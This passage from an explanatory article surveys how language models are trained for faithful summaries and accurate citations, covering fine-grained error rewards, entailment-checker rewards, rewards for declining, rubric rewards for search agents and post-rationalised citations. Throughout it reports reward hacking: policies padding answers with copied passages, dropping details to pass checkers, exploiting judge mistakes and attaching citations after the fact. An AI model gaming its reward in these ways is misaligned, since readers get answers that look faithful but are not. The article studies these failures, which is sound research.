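Cited answers fall in between. WebGPT and GopherCite can't invent quotes, which rules out one of the tactics Wen and colleagues saw, but they can still choose quotes selectively. Nakano and colleagues predicted that training would encourage such cherry-picking. The Belphins example fits that prediction, but a handful of examples from a flawed training run is weak evidence.

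Training on users' votes carries more risk than training on paid raters' judgments. Most users don't open the sources, so a reward model that learns from their votes is in much the same position as one that never saw the passage. Chandna and colleagues call this a bug in an experiment, but it may fairly describe a product trained on users' votes. They accept that optimising for users' feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, but think the evidence that training on paid raters' judgments does so is much weaker.

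Raters found invented content more than twice as often in InstructGPT's outputs as in the supervised model's. If preference training also made invented details harder to spot, the real gap would be even wider. For the same reason, raters may have overestimated the improvement in accuracy for the Reddit summaries, though this is less likely because the posts are so short.

A simple experiment would settle whether training for approval makes errors harder to notice. Researchers could take summaries or cited answers from a model before and after preference training, have experts find every unsupported claim without a time limit, and give ordinary raters a few minutes with each text. If the raters miss a larger share of the unsupported claims after training, counting the errors they find will make the trained model look more faithful than it is.

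## What is gained by judging single claims?

A rater who can record only which text is better passes on little of what they found, even if they caught every error. People or an automatic checker can instead judge each sentence or claim separately. Someone still has to decide how to combine those judgments into a reward, and that choice has a large effect on what the policy learns.

### Ten sentences, one verdict

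A ten-sentence summary of a council report on Harwick bridge might be accurate except for its seventh sentence, which gives the end of the lorry ban as March instead of June. If a rater prefers another summary, the reward model learns to score this one lower, and training makes all ten sentences less likely, including the nine accurate ones. If the rater prefers this summary because it covers more of the report, training makes the wrong month more likely along with the rest of the summary.

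Over many comparisons, the effects of the other nine sentences average out, but slowly. Suppose each sentence has a 10% chance of being false, and the rater counts errors perfectly and cares about nothing else. A summary whose seventh sentence is false then has more errors than one whose seventh sentence is true 67% of the time, the same number 22% of the time, and fewer 11% of the time. So a third of these comparisons are uninformative or misleading about the seventh sentence. Real raters also miss errors and care about coverage and style, which weakens the signal further.

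### Marking the errors

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked raters to highlight each error in a model's answer and label its type. (Zeqiu Wu led this study, and Jeff Wu led the one on summarising books.) The model had to answer an ambiguous question using the Wikipedia passages supplied with it. Raters checked facts only against those passages, so a "factual error" here means that the answer was unfaithful to them.

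The team fine-tuned T5-large, a small Google model, on 1,000 human-written answers. The fine-tuned model then wrote one answer to each of about 2,850 further questions for the raters to mark up. The team trained a separate reward model for each type of error.

| Error | Unit judged | Weight | Agreement between raters | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence | 0.3 | 83% | 69.6% |
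| Wrong or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 0.5 | 92% | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 0.3 | 85% | 70.9% |

The accuracy in the last row is for choosing the more complete of two answers. A reward model trained on ordinary whole-text preferences managed only 57.2%, where guessing gives 50%. (The 92% agreement on facts is a little flattering, since most sentences contain no factual error.)

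The reward models for relevance and facts give +1 or −1 to each unit, and the training multiplies each score by its weight. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an answer claiming that water takes longer to boil at high altitudes because it boils at a lower temperature there. The first claim is relevant but false, so its reward is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The explanation is relevant and accurate, so its reward is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. PPO receives each reward at the end of the sentence it belongs to, so it can penalize the false claim without penalizing the accurate explanation.

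The same raters also compared whole answers in the usual way, in pairs drawn from four answers to each question. Each task took about six minutes per question, so the two methods used about the same amount of human time.

| Model | Sentences flagged for factual errors |
|---|---|
| Supervised, 1,000 human answers | 25.1% |
| Supervised, all 3,853 human answers | 24.4% |
| Trained on whole-text preferences | 21.9% |
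| Trained on marked errors | 18.4% |

These flags come from the factuality reward model, which the last system was trained to score well on, so they overstate its lead. But people who marked up answers to 200 questions also found that this system made fewer factual errors than the preference-trained model. Training on preferences did reduce factual errors considerably, but it also led to more irrelevant and repetitive text.

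Raters judged the answer from the model trained on marked errors better overall 30.5% of the time and the answer from the preference-trained model better 24.5% of the time, with the rest tied. With only 200 questions, that gap could easily be due to chance. The gain in accuracy was clearer than any gain in approval, similar to what Liu and colleagues found with search engines.

### Paying for copied sentences

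The factuality reward model often went wrong on sentences that rephrased a passage heavily instead of copying it. That alone gives the policy a reason to copy. The weights give it another. A copied sentence is always supported, so it should earn 0.5 for its facts. If it is irrelevant, it loses 0.3, which still leaves 0.2 more than writing nothing. (A sentence with two irrelevant parts loses 0.6, so it no longer pays.)

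When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward model, answers grew by about three-quarters and filled up with copied passages. Lowering its weight from 0.3 to 0.2 had a milder effect of the same kind, making answers 11% longer and raising the share of sentences judged factual from 81.6% to 86.0%. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.4 made answers 24% shorter and reduced the share to 76.0%. Some of the apparent improvement in faithfulness therefore comes from more quotation.

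Without the factuality reward model, the policy gave direct answers but made little use of the passages. When asked the cost of raising the cruise ship Costa Concordia, it answered about $2 billion, which is the passage's figure for the entire disaster, including compensation to victims and scrapping the ship.

### An entailment model as the judge

Marking errors requires human labour, which Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) replaced with an entailment model in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), a survey, describes a 2018 summariser that already used an entailment score as its reward.

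In Roit and colleagues' version, the reward is the logarithm of the probability, estimated by an entailment model, that the article entails the summary. The reward is about −0.1 when that probability is 90% and about −2.3 when it is 10%. A KL penalty keeps the policy near the supervised model. Each summary gets one score, but the summaries are single sentences, so each score covers only a few claims.

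The experiments mainly used XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the summary of the rest. That sentence often includes details that appear nowhere else in the article. Three raters judged each model's summaries of 100 articles, answering "no" if a summary contained even the slightest unsupported detail.

| Model (11 billion parameters) | Supported, according to raters | Supported, according to the entailment model | Average length in tokens |
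|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 27.3% | 63.9% | 21.7 |
| Supervised, after removing unsupported examples | 31.3% | 74.5% | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, stronger KL penalty | 39.0% | 83.2% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, weaker KL penalty | 56.6% | 94.7% | 17.7 |

The share of faithful summaries doubled, far exceeding the margins of error of 5 or 6 points. Using the entailment model only to clean up the training examples achieved little by comparison. The human-written references scored 23.6%, so training a model to imitate them could hardly have done better.

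The summaries became 18% shorter, but raters judged them better at picking out the important information (78.0%, up from 61.6%). Of 60 cases in which the entailment model's classification of a summary changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported, the policy had dropped a detail in 27 and used a vaguer phrase in 13. One summary first said that two astronauts had "landed in Florida" and later that they had "returned to Earth". Another still reported that two people were arrested after a boy's death, but no longer mentioned that they were suspected of manslaughter. The later version is less likely to be wrong, but a reader may well want to know what the arrests were for.

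A small model, with 220 million parameters, learned to score well with the entailment model using summaries half as long as the references. Under the same settings, larger models changed the length of their summaries only slightly. Roit and colleagues suspect that larger models generalise better, and that a larger starting model also makes the KL penalty more effective against uninformative summaries.

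More seriously, the table also shows that training removed the errors the entailment model could detect and left the rest. Before training, the entailment model rejected 36% of the summaries and raters rejected 73%, so it could have caught at most half of the bad ones. After training with the weaker penalty, it rejected about 5% and raters still rejected 43%, so it could catch at most an eighth. These limits are approximate because the raters saw a sample and the entailment model scored the full test set.

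According to the raters' notes, 28 of 39 summaries that most raters still rejected had added a name, number, place or role that the article didn't give. One called a man the Irish ambassador, though the article gave him no title. The entailment model had passed most of these summaries, perhaps because it relied on its own background knowledge as well as the article. Measuring the result with that model would have given 95% faithfulness, whereas people found 57%.

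Roit and colleagues also checked Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had released from their preference-trained model. The entailment checker passed 94.6% of these, compared with 94.1% for Roit and colleagues' own supervised model and 99.4% for their entailment-trained model. The highest-scoring model had again been trained on the check used to score it, and the preference-trained model's summaries were about a third longer than the supervised model's, which gave them more room for errors. A separate automatic measure based on questions and answers also ranked the entailment-trained model first, by about 3 points, with the other two almost level.

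### Preference pairs labelled by a program

A checker can also produce preference pairs for DPO. The policy writes several summaries of a document, the checker scores them, and the higher-scoring summary in each pair becomes the preferred one.

Wu and colleagues labelled pairs in this way for one of their reward models. A program matched each part of an answer to the most similar sentence in the passages, did the same for a version that a rater had corrected, and marked whichever answer left out less as the better one. This produced 6,821 pairs without further human comparisons. For GopherCite, Menick and colleagues had similarly generated pairs from a fact-checking dataset.

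Even if the checker judges claims one by one, DPO receives only one label for each text in a pair, preferred or rejected. Someone therefore has to choose a rule for combining the claim judgments, and that rule can matter more than the checker. Suppose summary A makes ten claims, nine of them supported, and summary B makes four, all supported. A ranks higher by the number of supported claims, but B ranks higher by the share of claims supported.

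| Rule | Summary A | Summary B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for each supported claim, −1 for each unsupported one | 8 | 4 | A |
| Share of claims supported | 90% | 100% | B |
| 1 if every claim is supported, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | B |

The sum rule rewards length when most claims are supported, as happened with copied passages. The other two rules reward dropping any claim that is less certain than the rest. The all-or-nothing rule penalises long texts most. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being supported, a five-claim summary passes 77% of the time and a ten-claim summary 60%.

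One way to recover the lost information is to build pairs that differ in a single claim, such as "Lorries must use the ring road until May" and the same sentence with "March". DPO's loss sums the change in log-probability over each text's tokens and subtracts one total from the other. The words before the month are identical, so their contributions cancel and the model learns only from the month. Raters' minimal corrections, which Wu and colleagues also collected, are a natural source of such pairs.

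Random labeling mistakes do less damage than consistent ones. If a checker picks the wrong summary at random 13% of the time, the loss is lowest when the better summary scores 1.9 points higher, since σ(1.9) is about 87%. The policy still learns to favor the better summary, but less strongly. Roit and colleagues' entailment model, however, often passed invented job titles. If a checker always passes them, its labels never discourage them, and labeling more pairs would not help.

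### A reward for declining

The simplest way for a model to avoid an unsupported claim is to decline to answer. GopherCite declined when its reward model's score fell below a threshold set outside the model. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) taught the policy itself when to decline. They trained MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B with a variant of GRPO on three kinds of task.

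- Short questions came with no source. They included trivia and mathematical problems, a quarter of which had no answer.
- Long questions with a reference came with a document of about 8,000 to 20,000 tokens.
- Long questions without a reference had supporting documents too, but only the judge saw them.

Only the tasks with a reference test faithfulness to a source that the policy can read. The others test what it knows.

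For short questions, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0, and declining 0.1. (An answer in the wrong format lost 0.2.) If the policy has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

so answering pays whenever p is above 0.1. In general, with rewards c for a correct answer, w for a wrong one and d for declining, the policy should answer when

p > (d − w) / (c − w)

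A 10% threshold is very permissive, because a policy that followed it exactly would still guess when it had an 11% chance of being right. A reward of 0.5 for declining would raise the threshold to 50%, and so would a reward of 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer.

The results on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, fit the rule fairly well. Before training, Qwen3-4B answered about 73% of the questions, and fewer than 4% of its answers were right, so it would have done better to decline. After training, it answered only about 15%, and about 12% of those answers were right, compared with 13% for MiMo. Both models thus ended up just above 10%, though an average over all answered questions can't show exactly how likely an answer must be to be right before a model gives it. On the easier TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%, while its correct ones rose from 33.7%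 to 45.4%.

GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers, so even a reward of 0.1 can affect training. If three attempts at a question are wrong and one declines, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.1, and the standard formula gives the one that declined an advantage of 1.73. A correct answer earning 1 in its place would have had the same advantage. This may be why MiMo quickly learned to decline. In its first 40 training steps, wrong answers on TriviaQA fell steeply while correct ones barely increased.

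Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know." When they left the instruction out of the test prompts, the model didn't decline a single unanswerable question. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.

### What the missing claims would have said

For long answers, Wang and colleagues used the all-or-nothing rule. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, split each answer into claims and checked them against the document. The policy received a reward of 1 if every claim was supported and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for garbled text and up to 0.2 for too little information.

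The penalty for brevity is weak, since a short answer that is certain to be right scores 0.8. A detailed answer scores 1 if it is flawless and 0 if it contains a single error, so it has the higher expected score only if its chance of being flawless is above 80%. With ten independent claims, each would need about a 98% chance of being correct.

Both models' answers became much shorter. On FACTS Grounding, which asks questions about a supplied document, MiMo's average number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 5.4, and the share of its answers with no unsupported claim rose from 35.0% to 79.4%. The figures below combine these claim counts with the accuracy of individual claims.

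| Claims per answer | MiMo before | MiMo after | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 12.1 | 5.1 | 7.1 | 3.9 |
| Unsupported | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

MiMo's output lost seven supported claims and fewer than two unsupported ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the seven were, which can't be determined from the counts. The loss matters little if they were padding, but it matters if one was an exception buried in a contract. GPT-OSS-120B also judged this test, so the policy may also have learned to make some of the errors that GPT-OSS-120B misses.

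The team tried two other ways to keep answers informative. In one, a language model compared each answer with the original model's and rewarded it for being more informative. This hardly increased the number of claims, perhaps because the original's long answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the short ones. The other rewarded the policy for making as many claims as the original model. Answers got longer, but this was the least accurate version on all three long-answer tests. Rewarding the share of supported claims instead of applying the all-or-nothing rule made individual claims slightly more accurate and had little effect on whole answers.

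### How much to trust each verdict

The results also depended on the judge. In preliminary runs, Wang and colleagues got worse results with Gemini-Flash than with GPT-OSS-120B, which was stricter but sometimes hallucinated. It makes sense to give less weight to verdicts that are less reliable.

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, estimate reliability by removing evidence. Their policy answers questions from Wikipedia extracts, and GPT-4o splits its written reasoning into single facts, recording which tokens each fact came from. A small entailment model gives each fact a support score h between 0 and 1, which becomes r = 2h − 1, so that 1 means supported and −1 unsupported. A program then deletes the evidence sentence most similar to the fact, and the entailment model scores it again. If the verdict really rested on that sentence, the score should change. With Δ as the size of the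 change in r, the weight is

w = σ( (Δ − 0.16) / 0.2 )

The tokens that state the fact then get a mixture of the whole text's advantage A and the fact's own verdict:

new advantage = (1 − w) A + w r |A|

Here are three invented claims of the kind an answer about Harwick bridge might contain.

| Claim | Score h | Score without the nearest sentence | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorries must use the ring road until May (in the article) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
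| The repairs used local steel (invented, but the checker passes it) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Drivers must pay a toll (invented, and the checker rejects it) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The method works as intended on the claim about steel. If the text as a whole did badly, with an advantage of −1, fully trusting the checker would give this claim +0.70 and make it more likely. With the low weight, the claim gets −0.36 instead and becomes less likely.

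The formula handles the toll claim badly. The checker is right to reject it, but the article never mentions a toll, so there is no evidence to remove and the score can't fall much further. The verdict therefore gets a low weight. If the rest of the text did well, with an advantage of +1, the toll claim gets +0.41 and becomes more likely. Full trust in the checker would have given it −0.90. A true claim supported by two separate sentences would also get too little weight, because deleting one leaves the other.

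Xie and colleagues have evidence that the weights are useful on average. When people checked the verdicts of three entailment models, accuracy rose steadily with Δ for each model. The pattern may still differ between approvals and rejections. In training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full method averaged 25.4 on four tests of hallucination. The average was 24.4 when either every verdict counted fully or every token in a sentence shared the same verdict. Ordinary GRPO on the same data, which rewarded only the format and the final answer, averaged 23.2.

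Those gains are small, and most of the tests measure whether answers are true but supply no source. A summariser would be a harder case for this weighting, because the details it invents are often absent from the document.

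## How are search agents trained to cite correctly?

WebGPT's raters compared whole answers along with their quotes. Many newer search agents (language models that run a long series of searches before they answer) are trained without raters. A program compares the agent's final answer with a known correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This check is easy to repeat for thousands of attempts, and a confident tone doesn't raise the reward. But the reward depends only on the final answer, not on the citations or anything else in the response.

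### What a correct answer can hide

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its training data, which a program generated by chaining facts together. A charity raises money for three health organisations. One of them moved into a former college in a city known for its stone buildings. Buses from that city reach a major highway, and a scenic stretch of the highway later became a separate road. The question is who took over that road in the early 1970s.

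An agent trained only on final answers correctly named the St. Lawrence Parks Commission. It recognised the road mentioned at the end of the question but never identified the city, which is Kingston, Ontario. In its notes, it guessed Ottawa and St. Paul. It received the same reward as an agent that had checked every step.

The shortcut fails on harder questions. When asked the nationality of a journalist whom a spy had helped with a novel, the same agent identified the journalist as David Ignatius and answered "American". It accurately cited a page describing Ignatius as an American journalist, but the question was about Godfrey Blunden, an Australian.

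Rewarding only correct answers can also damage citations directly. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions from five retrieved passages. (Chengyu Huang, who led this study, is not the Huang whose team reproduced OpenAI's summarisation work.) The table shows results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions.

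| Rewards used in training | Correct facts included | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and citations | 40.2% | 77.7% | 75.0% |
| Correctness only | 41.3% | 49.5% | 67.5% |
| Citations only | 39.8% | 79.4% | 75.7% |

Dropping the citation rewards gained about one point of correctness and lost 28 points of citation recall.

### A reward for each citation

The model of Huang and colleagues first imitated cited answers written by ChatGPT. It then trained on three rewards, each worth plus or minus 0.2:

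- for each fact on a list of expected facts, whether the answer includes it;
- for each sentence, whether the cited passages together support it;
- for each citation, whether it helps to support its sentence.

An entailment model makes the last two judgments. As in the work on marked errors, training applies each reward to the part of the answer it concerns, so a bad citation is penalised at its closing bracket rather than across the whole answer.

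The best version used these rewards in two stages. First, the model generated several continuations at each sentence, kept the highest-scoring ones and trained on the resulting answers. It then trained further with PPO. On ELI5, citation recall rose from 49.7% to 60.9% and precision from 45.7% to 60.2%. Summing the same rewards into one score for the whole answer gave lower recall (55.6%) and precision (50.6%).

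These figures come from the same kind of automatic check that training rewarded the model for passing, so they probably overstate the improvement. On ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions the model had not trained on, the share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 51.3% to 66.1%, but the share of factually accurate claims barely changed, from 83.5% to 83.8%.

Huang and colleagues read 30 of the final model's responses and found that nearly two-thirds of the citation errors were misreadings of the cited passages. Most of the rest were citations to irrelevant passages. In some of these cases, the search had found nothing useful, and the model seems to have answered from memory and attached a citation anyway.

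### Rubrics made from the question

Huang and colleagues gave their model the passages, but an agent that finds its own pages needs a reward that also covers the search. Zhang and colleagues built such a reward from the structure of the questions. Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts, with placeholders for the things the agent has to identify. For the highway question, one fact might be "E1 is a hospital that moved into a former college in E2". These facts are the rubrics, or marking criteria. After each attempt, a judge model (DeepSeek-V3.2) and a program mark the response as follows.

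1. The judge looks for the name of every hidden entity in the final response. A rubric goes forward only if the response names all of its entities.
2. The program collects what the agent retrieved from the pages it cites, up to 20 of them. The judge decides whether this material fully supports each remaining rubric, with the names filled in.
3. The program links rubrics that share an entity and keeps only those with a chain of links to the final answer.

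The rubric score is the number of remaining rubrics divided by the original total. An agent that correctly names the hospital and the city but never connects them to the road gets no credit for them.

The score then enters the total reward for an attempt:

R = (1 − α) × correct + α × correct × (rubric score / best rubric score in the group)

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, α is 0.3, and the group is the set of attempts at the same question. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, however well it is cited. A correct answer that satisfies no rubrics gets 0.7. A correct answer that satisfies four of ten rubrics, when the best attempt in the group satisfies eight, gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

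The extra 0.3 can affect training more than its size suggests. Suppose all eight attempts at a question are correct, so GRPO would learn nothing from an answer-only reward. With the extra reward, if four attempts earn 1 and four earn 0.85, the average is 0.925 and the standard deviation is 0.075. The advantages are then +1 and −1, the same as if half the answers had been wrong.

The reward is less strict than ordinary citation accuracy in two ways. First, the judge checks each fact against all the cited pages together, so the reward doesn't penalize a citation attached to the wrong sentence or an irrelevant page within the limit of 20. Second, the rubrics come from the question, so the judge doesn't check any claim in the response that the rubrics don't cover.

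### Scores and ablations

Zhang and colleagues trained agents with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters and tested them on four sets of difficult search questions. With the same text limit as in training, average accuracy was higher with the rubric reward than with an answer-only reward, by 5.1 points for the small agent and 2.6 for the large one. When the agents could use twice as much text, the gains were 8.0 and 6.0 points.

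They also removed parts of the method from the small agent to see what each contributed. The averages below are calculated from the paper's four scores at the longer length.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Imitation of example searches only | 30.3% |
| Answer reward added | 28.7% |
| Answer and rubric rewards | 36.6% |
| The same, without having to name hidden entities | 34.3% |
| The same, without the link to the answer | 31.9% |
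| The same, with rubric credit for wrong answers too | 27.1% |

Rewarding wrong answers for meeting rubrics was worse than having no rubric reward at all. Early in training, when few attempts at a question were correct, well-documented wrong answers could score above average, and the policy learned from them. Changing the balance also lowered the average, to 32.4% when α was raised to 0.5 and to 30.8% when it was cut to 0.1.

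The table doesn't include an agent whose entities and links were checked but whose citations were not, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from citing evidence and how much from having to work through the whole question.

All these figures also measure whether answers are correct. The only direct evidence on citations comes from BrowseComp questions that every version of the large agent answered correctly. Each question had about ten rubrics.

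| Rubrics per question | Imitation only | Answer reward | Answer and rubric rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities named | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Also supported by cited pages | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Also linked to the answer | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

The answer-only reward made the agent's documentation worse, while the rubric reward made it better than it was originally. Even the best agent fully documented only about half of the facts behind its correct answers.

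A person checked the judge's decisions about support in ten responses and agreed with 95.1% of them. Those responses came from the agent before reinforcement learning, so the check should be repeated on the trained agent, which may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Long reports with no single answer

A research report on treatments for a rare disease, for example, has no short answer to compare with a reference. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Washington and partner institutions trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write such reports. They first trained it to imitate 16,000 examples from GPT-5, which included both long reports and short answers. They then trained it with GRPO on long-form questions. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini used them to score the model's answers.

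The judge gives each rubric 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score for a report is

S = (sum of weight × judge's score) / (sum of the positive weights)

For example, a report on Harwick bridge could have three invented rubrics: it gives the end date of the lorry ban (weight 3), explains the repairs (weight 1), and copies long passages (weight −2). A report that does all three scores (3 + 1 − 2) / 4 = 0.5. Without the copying, it would score 1.

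GPT-4.1 writes some rubrics before training, after a web search on the question. At each training step, it writes more by comparing several of the model's current reports and their search results. If one report mentions a relevant trial that the others missed, a new rubric can reward finding it. If the reports share a bad habit, a negative rubric can penalise it. The program then deletes any rubric on which all the reports score the same and keeps those on which scores vary most. The model also gets separate rewards for format, searching and citations.

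This second stage raised the average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, compared with 64.9 for OpenAI's Deep Research system. The comparison comes from DR Tulu's developers, and some of the commercial scores rest on samples of 100 questions. The average also reflects many qualities besides citation. The largest gain, from 72.3 to 88.3, was on a benchmark of scientific questions that scores citation precision and recall, among other things. Competing open systems did badly there partly because they wrote no citations. One of them, WebThinker-32B-DPO, has a name that refers to DPO, a method of training on preference pairs. This method evidently doesn't produce citations unless the pairs reward them.

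### Ways to game a citation reward

Shao and colleagues give word-for-word copying, which raises citation precision, as their example of a habit that a negative rubric can suppress.

The rewards used by Huang and colleagues can also encourage padding. Adding an irrelevant sentence with one good citation raises the total by 0.4, with 0.2 for the sentence and 0.2 for the citation. Adding an expected fact raises it by the same amount, from −0.2 to +0.2. In practice the answers grew only a little longer, perhaps because the step that chose continuations stopped after five sentences on most questions.

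If the judge looks at all the cited pages together, an agent could also cite everything, so Zhang and colleagues set the limit of 20. They also check that entities are linked to the answer, because without this check agents learned to find entities that fitted single rubrics but had nothing to do with the answer. For example, "a hospital in a former college" describes many hospitals, and a page about any of them would support the statement.

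None of these safeguards deals with cherry-picking, since the judge in *Chaining the Evidence* receives only material from cited pages. GPT-4.1, however, receives the search results when it writes new rubrics for DR Tulu, so it could in principle write one that penalises leaving out contrary evidence.

### Recovering an author's citation

Rewards can be computed from published papers without a judge, because their authors have already chosen the citations. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find the missing work in a passage from a computer science paper with one citation hidden. The model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, can search the Semantic Scholar index, read papers and select one, using at most five actions in total. The reward is 1 if it selects the cited paper and 0 otherwise.

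Training on 350 passages raised accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8% on 299 passages from papers published in 2025. GPT-5.4-mini scored 63.7% with the same tools, and the much larger Gemma 4 31B scored 72.0%. A program that searched for the first eight significant words of each passage and took the top result scored 35.5%.

Most of the gain came from better searching. The right paper appeared in the search results 68.1% of the time after training, up from 58.6%. When it did appear, the model selected it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%. An extra reward of 0.1 for making the right paper appear lowered accuracy to 52.0% with 350 training passages and made no clear difference with 1,000.

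Choi and colleagues call this reward a proxy, because matching the author's citation does not guarantee finding support for the claim. In a check of 100 test passages, the cited paper directly supported the claim in 68 and partly supported it in 5. In 20 it gave background, in 6 it was only related, and in one its role was unclear. For 15 of the passages, another paper could plausibly have been cited instead. The model therefore earns 1 for finding the cited paper even when it gives only background, and a different paper that supports the claim earns 0.

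The proxy is still useful, since a system can't cite the best source if its search never finds it. But the model writes no claims, so the training can't teach it to claim only what a source says. The result also lacks a comparison with a model trained to imitate successful searches, which might have done as well.

### Citations added after the fact

The rewards described so far check whether a cited source supports a claim or matches an expected source. A citation can pass either test even if the model didn't get the claim from that source. Suppose a model learned from its training data that the Harwick lorry ban ends in May. It writes that down, then finds an article in its search results that also gives May and cites it. The citation is accurate, but if the newspaper corrected the article to June, the model might still answer May.

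*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation. It calls a citation faithful only if the source both supports the statement and helped to cause it, which is stricter than requiring a text to be faithful to its source. Systems that write an answer first and search for citations afterwards can't meet this requirement. GopherCite's quotes, which it chose after writing the claim, may or may not have met it.

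The researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built to answer from documents. They took a short phrase that the model had given a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again. A few stray words shouldn't be enough for a citation, but when the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

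Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted words. The control matters most for documents the model already cites. The model cited these documents somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them. With the planted words, it cited them for the claim in question 11% to 20% of the time. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so their 55% may be too high if they counted citations anywhere in the answer.

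For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate is zero by design. Adding four words to such a passage moved the citation for 9% to 15% of claims on three question sets that used Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set that used other web pages. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon's summary instead.

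Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers. None was better than the original. Two showed no clear difference on any dataset, and the third, R-Search, was significantly worse on one, at 5.9% compared with 2.9%. The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so a small improvement remains possible. The agents, though trained to search, also had to answer from five fixed passages, and one declined to answer about half the questions in one dataset.

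Both experiments show that matching words can determine which source a model cites. They are weaker evidence about where the answers came from, because a model could read the fact in the Ledger article and then pick its citation carelessly. The cartoon summary doesn't support the claim either, since it offers only four words of an unfinished sentence. A reward for citing sources that support the claim might therefore catch many of these errors without measuring where the answers came from. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead have been following its instruction to answer from the passages, which now contained the words.

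One proposal is to plant words during training and penalise the model when its citation follows them. Nobody has reported trying this. Because the planted words always come at the end of a passage, a model could avoid the penalty by ignoring the last few words of every passage.

Whether an answer actually came from the source it cites matters more to some readers than to others. Someone who wants to know whether lorries can cross the bridge needs only a source that supports the answer. Wallat and colleagues have in mind law and medicine, where the documents are hard enough that a reader may not be able to judge without help whether they support the answer. It is also reasonable for a search agent to guess an answer and then look for evidence, provided that it would drop the guess if the evidence went against it.

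### Where people still come in

None of these reinforcement learning stages uses raters to compare outputs, but human choices still shape the rewards. The expected facts in Huang and colleagues' training come from existing question-answering datasets, and ATTRICITE depends on researchers' decisions about whom to cite. About 5,000 of DR Tulu's training questions came from real users of Search Arena and a scientific search tool, though GPT-4.1's rubrics, rather than users' votes, determined which reports were good. OpenAI has trained models on human comparisons since InstructGPT, so raters' preferences may have reached DR Tulu indirectly through GPT-4.1.

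Developers also have to decide how much citations should count toward the reward. Zhang and colleagues based 30% of the reward for a correct answer on its evidence, and gave evidence no credit when the answer was wrong. They judged that balance by how many questions the agent got right. Readers who have to check the answers might prefer a different balance, but the researchers didn't ask any.

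## How accurate are the summaries and citations of current systems?

When Liu and colleagues audited AI search engines in 2023, citations fully supported about half of the statements. Newer systems mostly score better in tests from 2025 and 2026, but these tests rarely measure the same thing. Some fail a whole answer for one unsupported claim, while others score each cited statement. Developers often publish error rates for questions that involve no source. Most independent tests also cover models that their developers have since replaced.

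### Answers from a supplied document

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, comes closest to testing faithfulness alone. People wrote requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields such as finance, medicine and law, and told the model to use only the document. Two language models judge each answer, and a single unsupported claim makes it fail. An answer also fails if it is too vague to meet the request, so a model can't score well by making very few claims. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives these scores, among others, for December 2025.

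| Model | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 36.2% |

The margins of error are 2 or 3 points, so some newer models really did score lower than older ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points lower than its predecessor, although it led the full set of FACTS tests, which also cover images, memory and search. By March 2026, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest, GPT-5.2 led on grounding with 76.2%, only 2 points above the best score in December.

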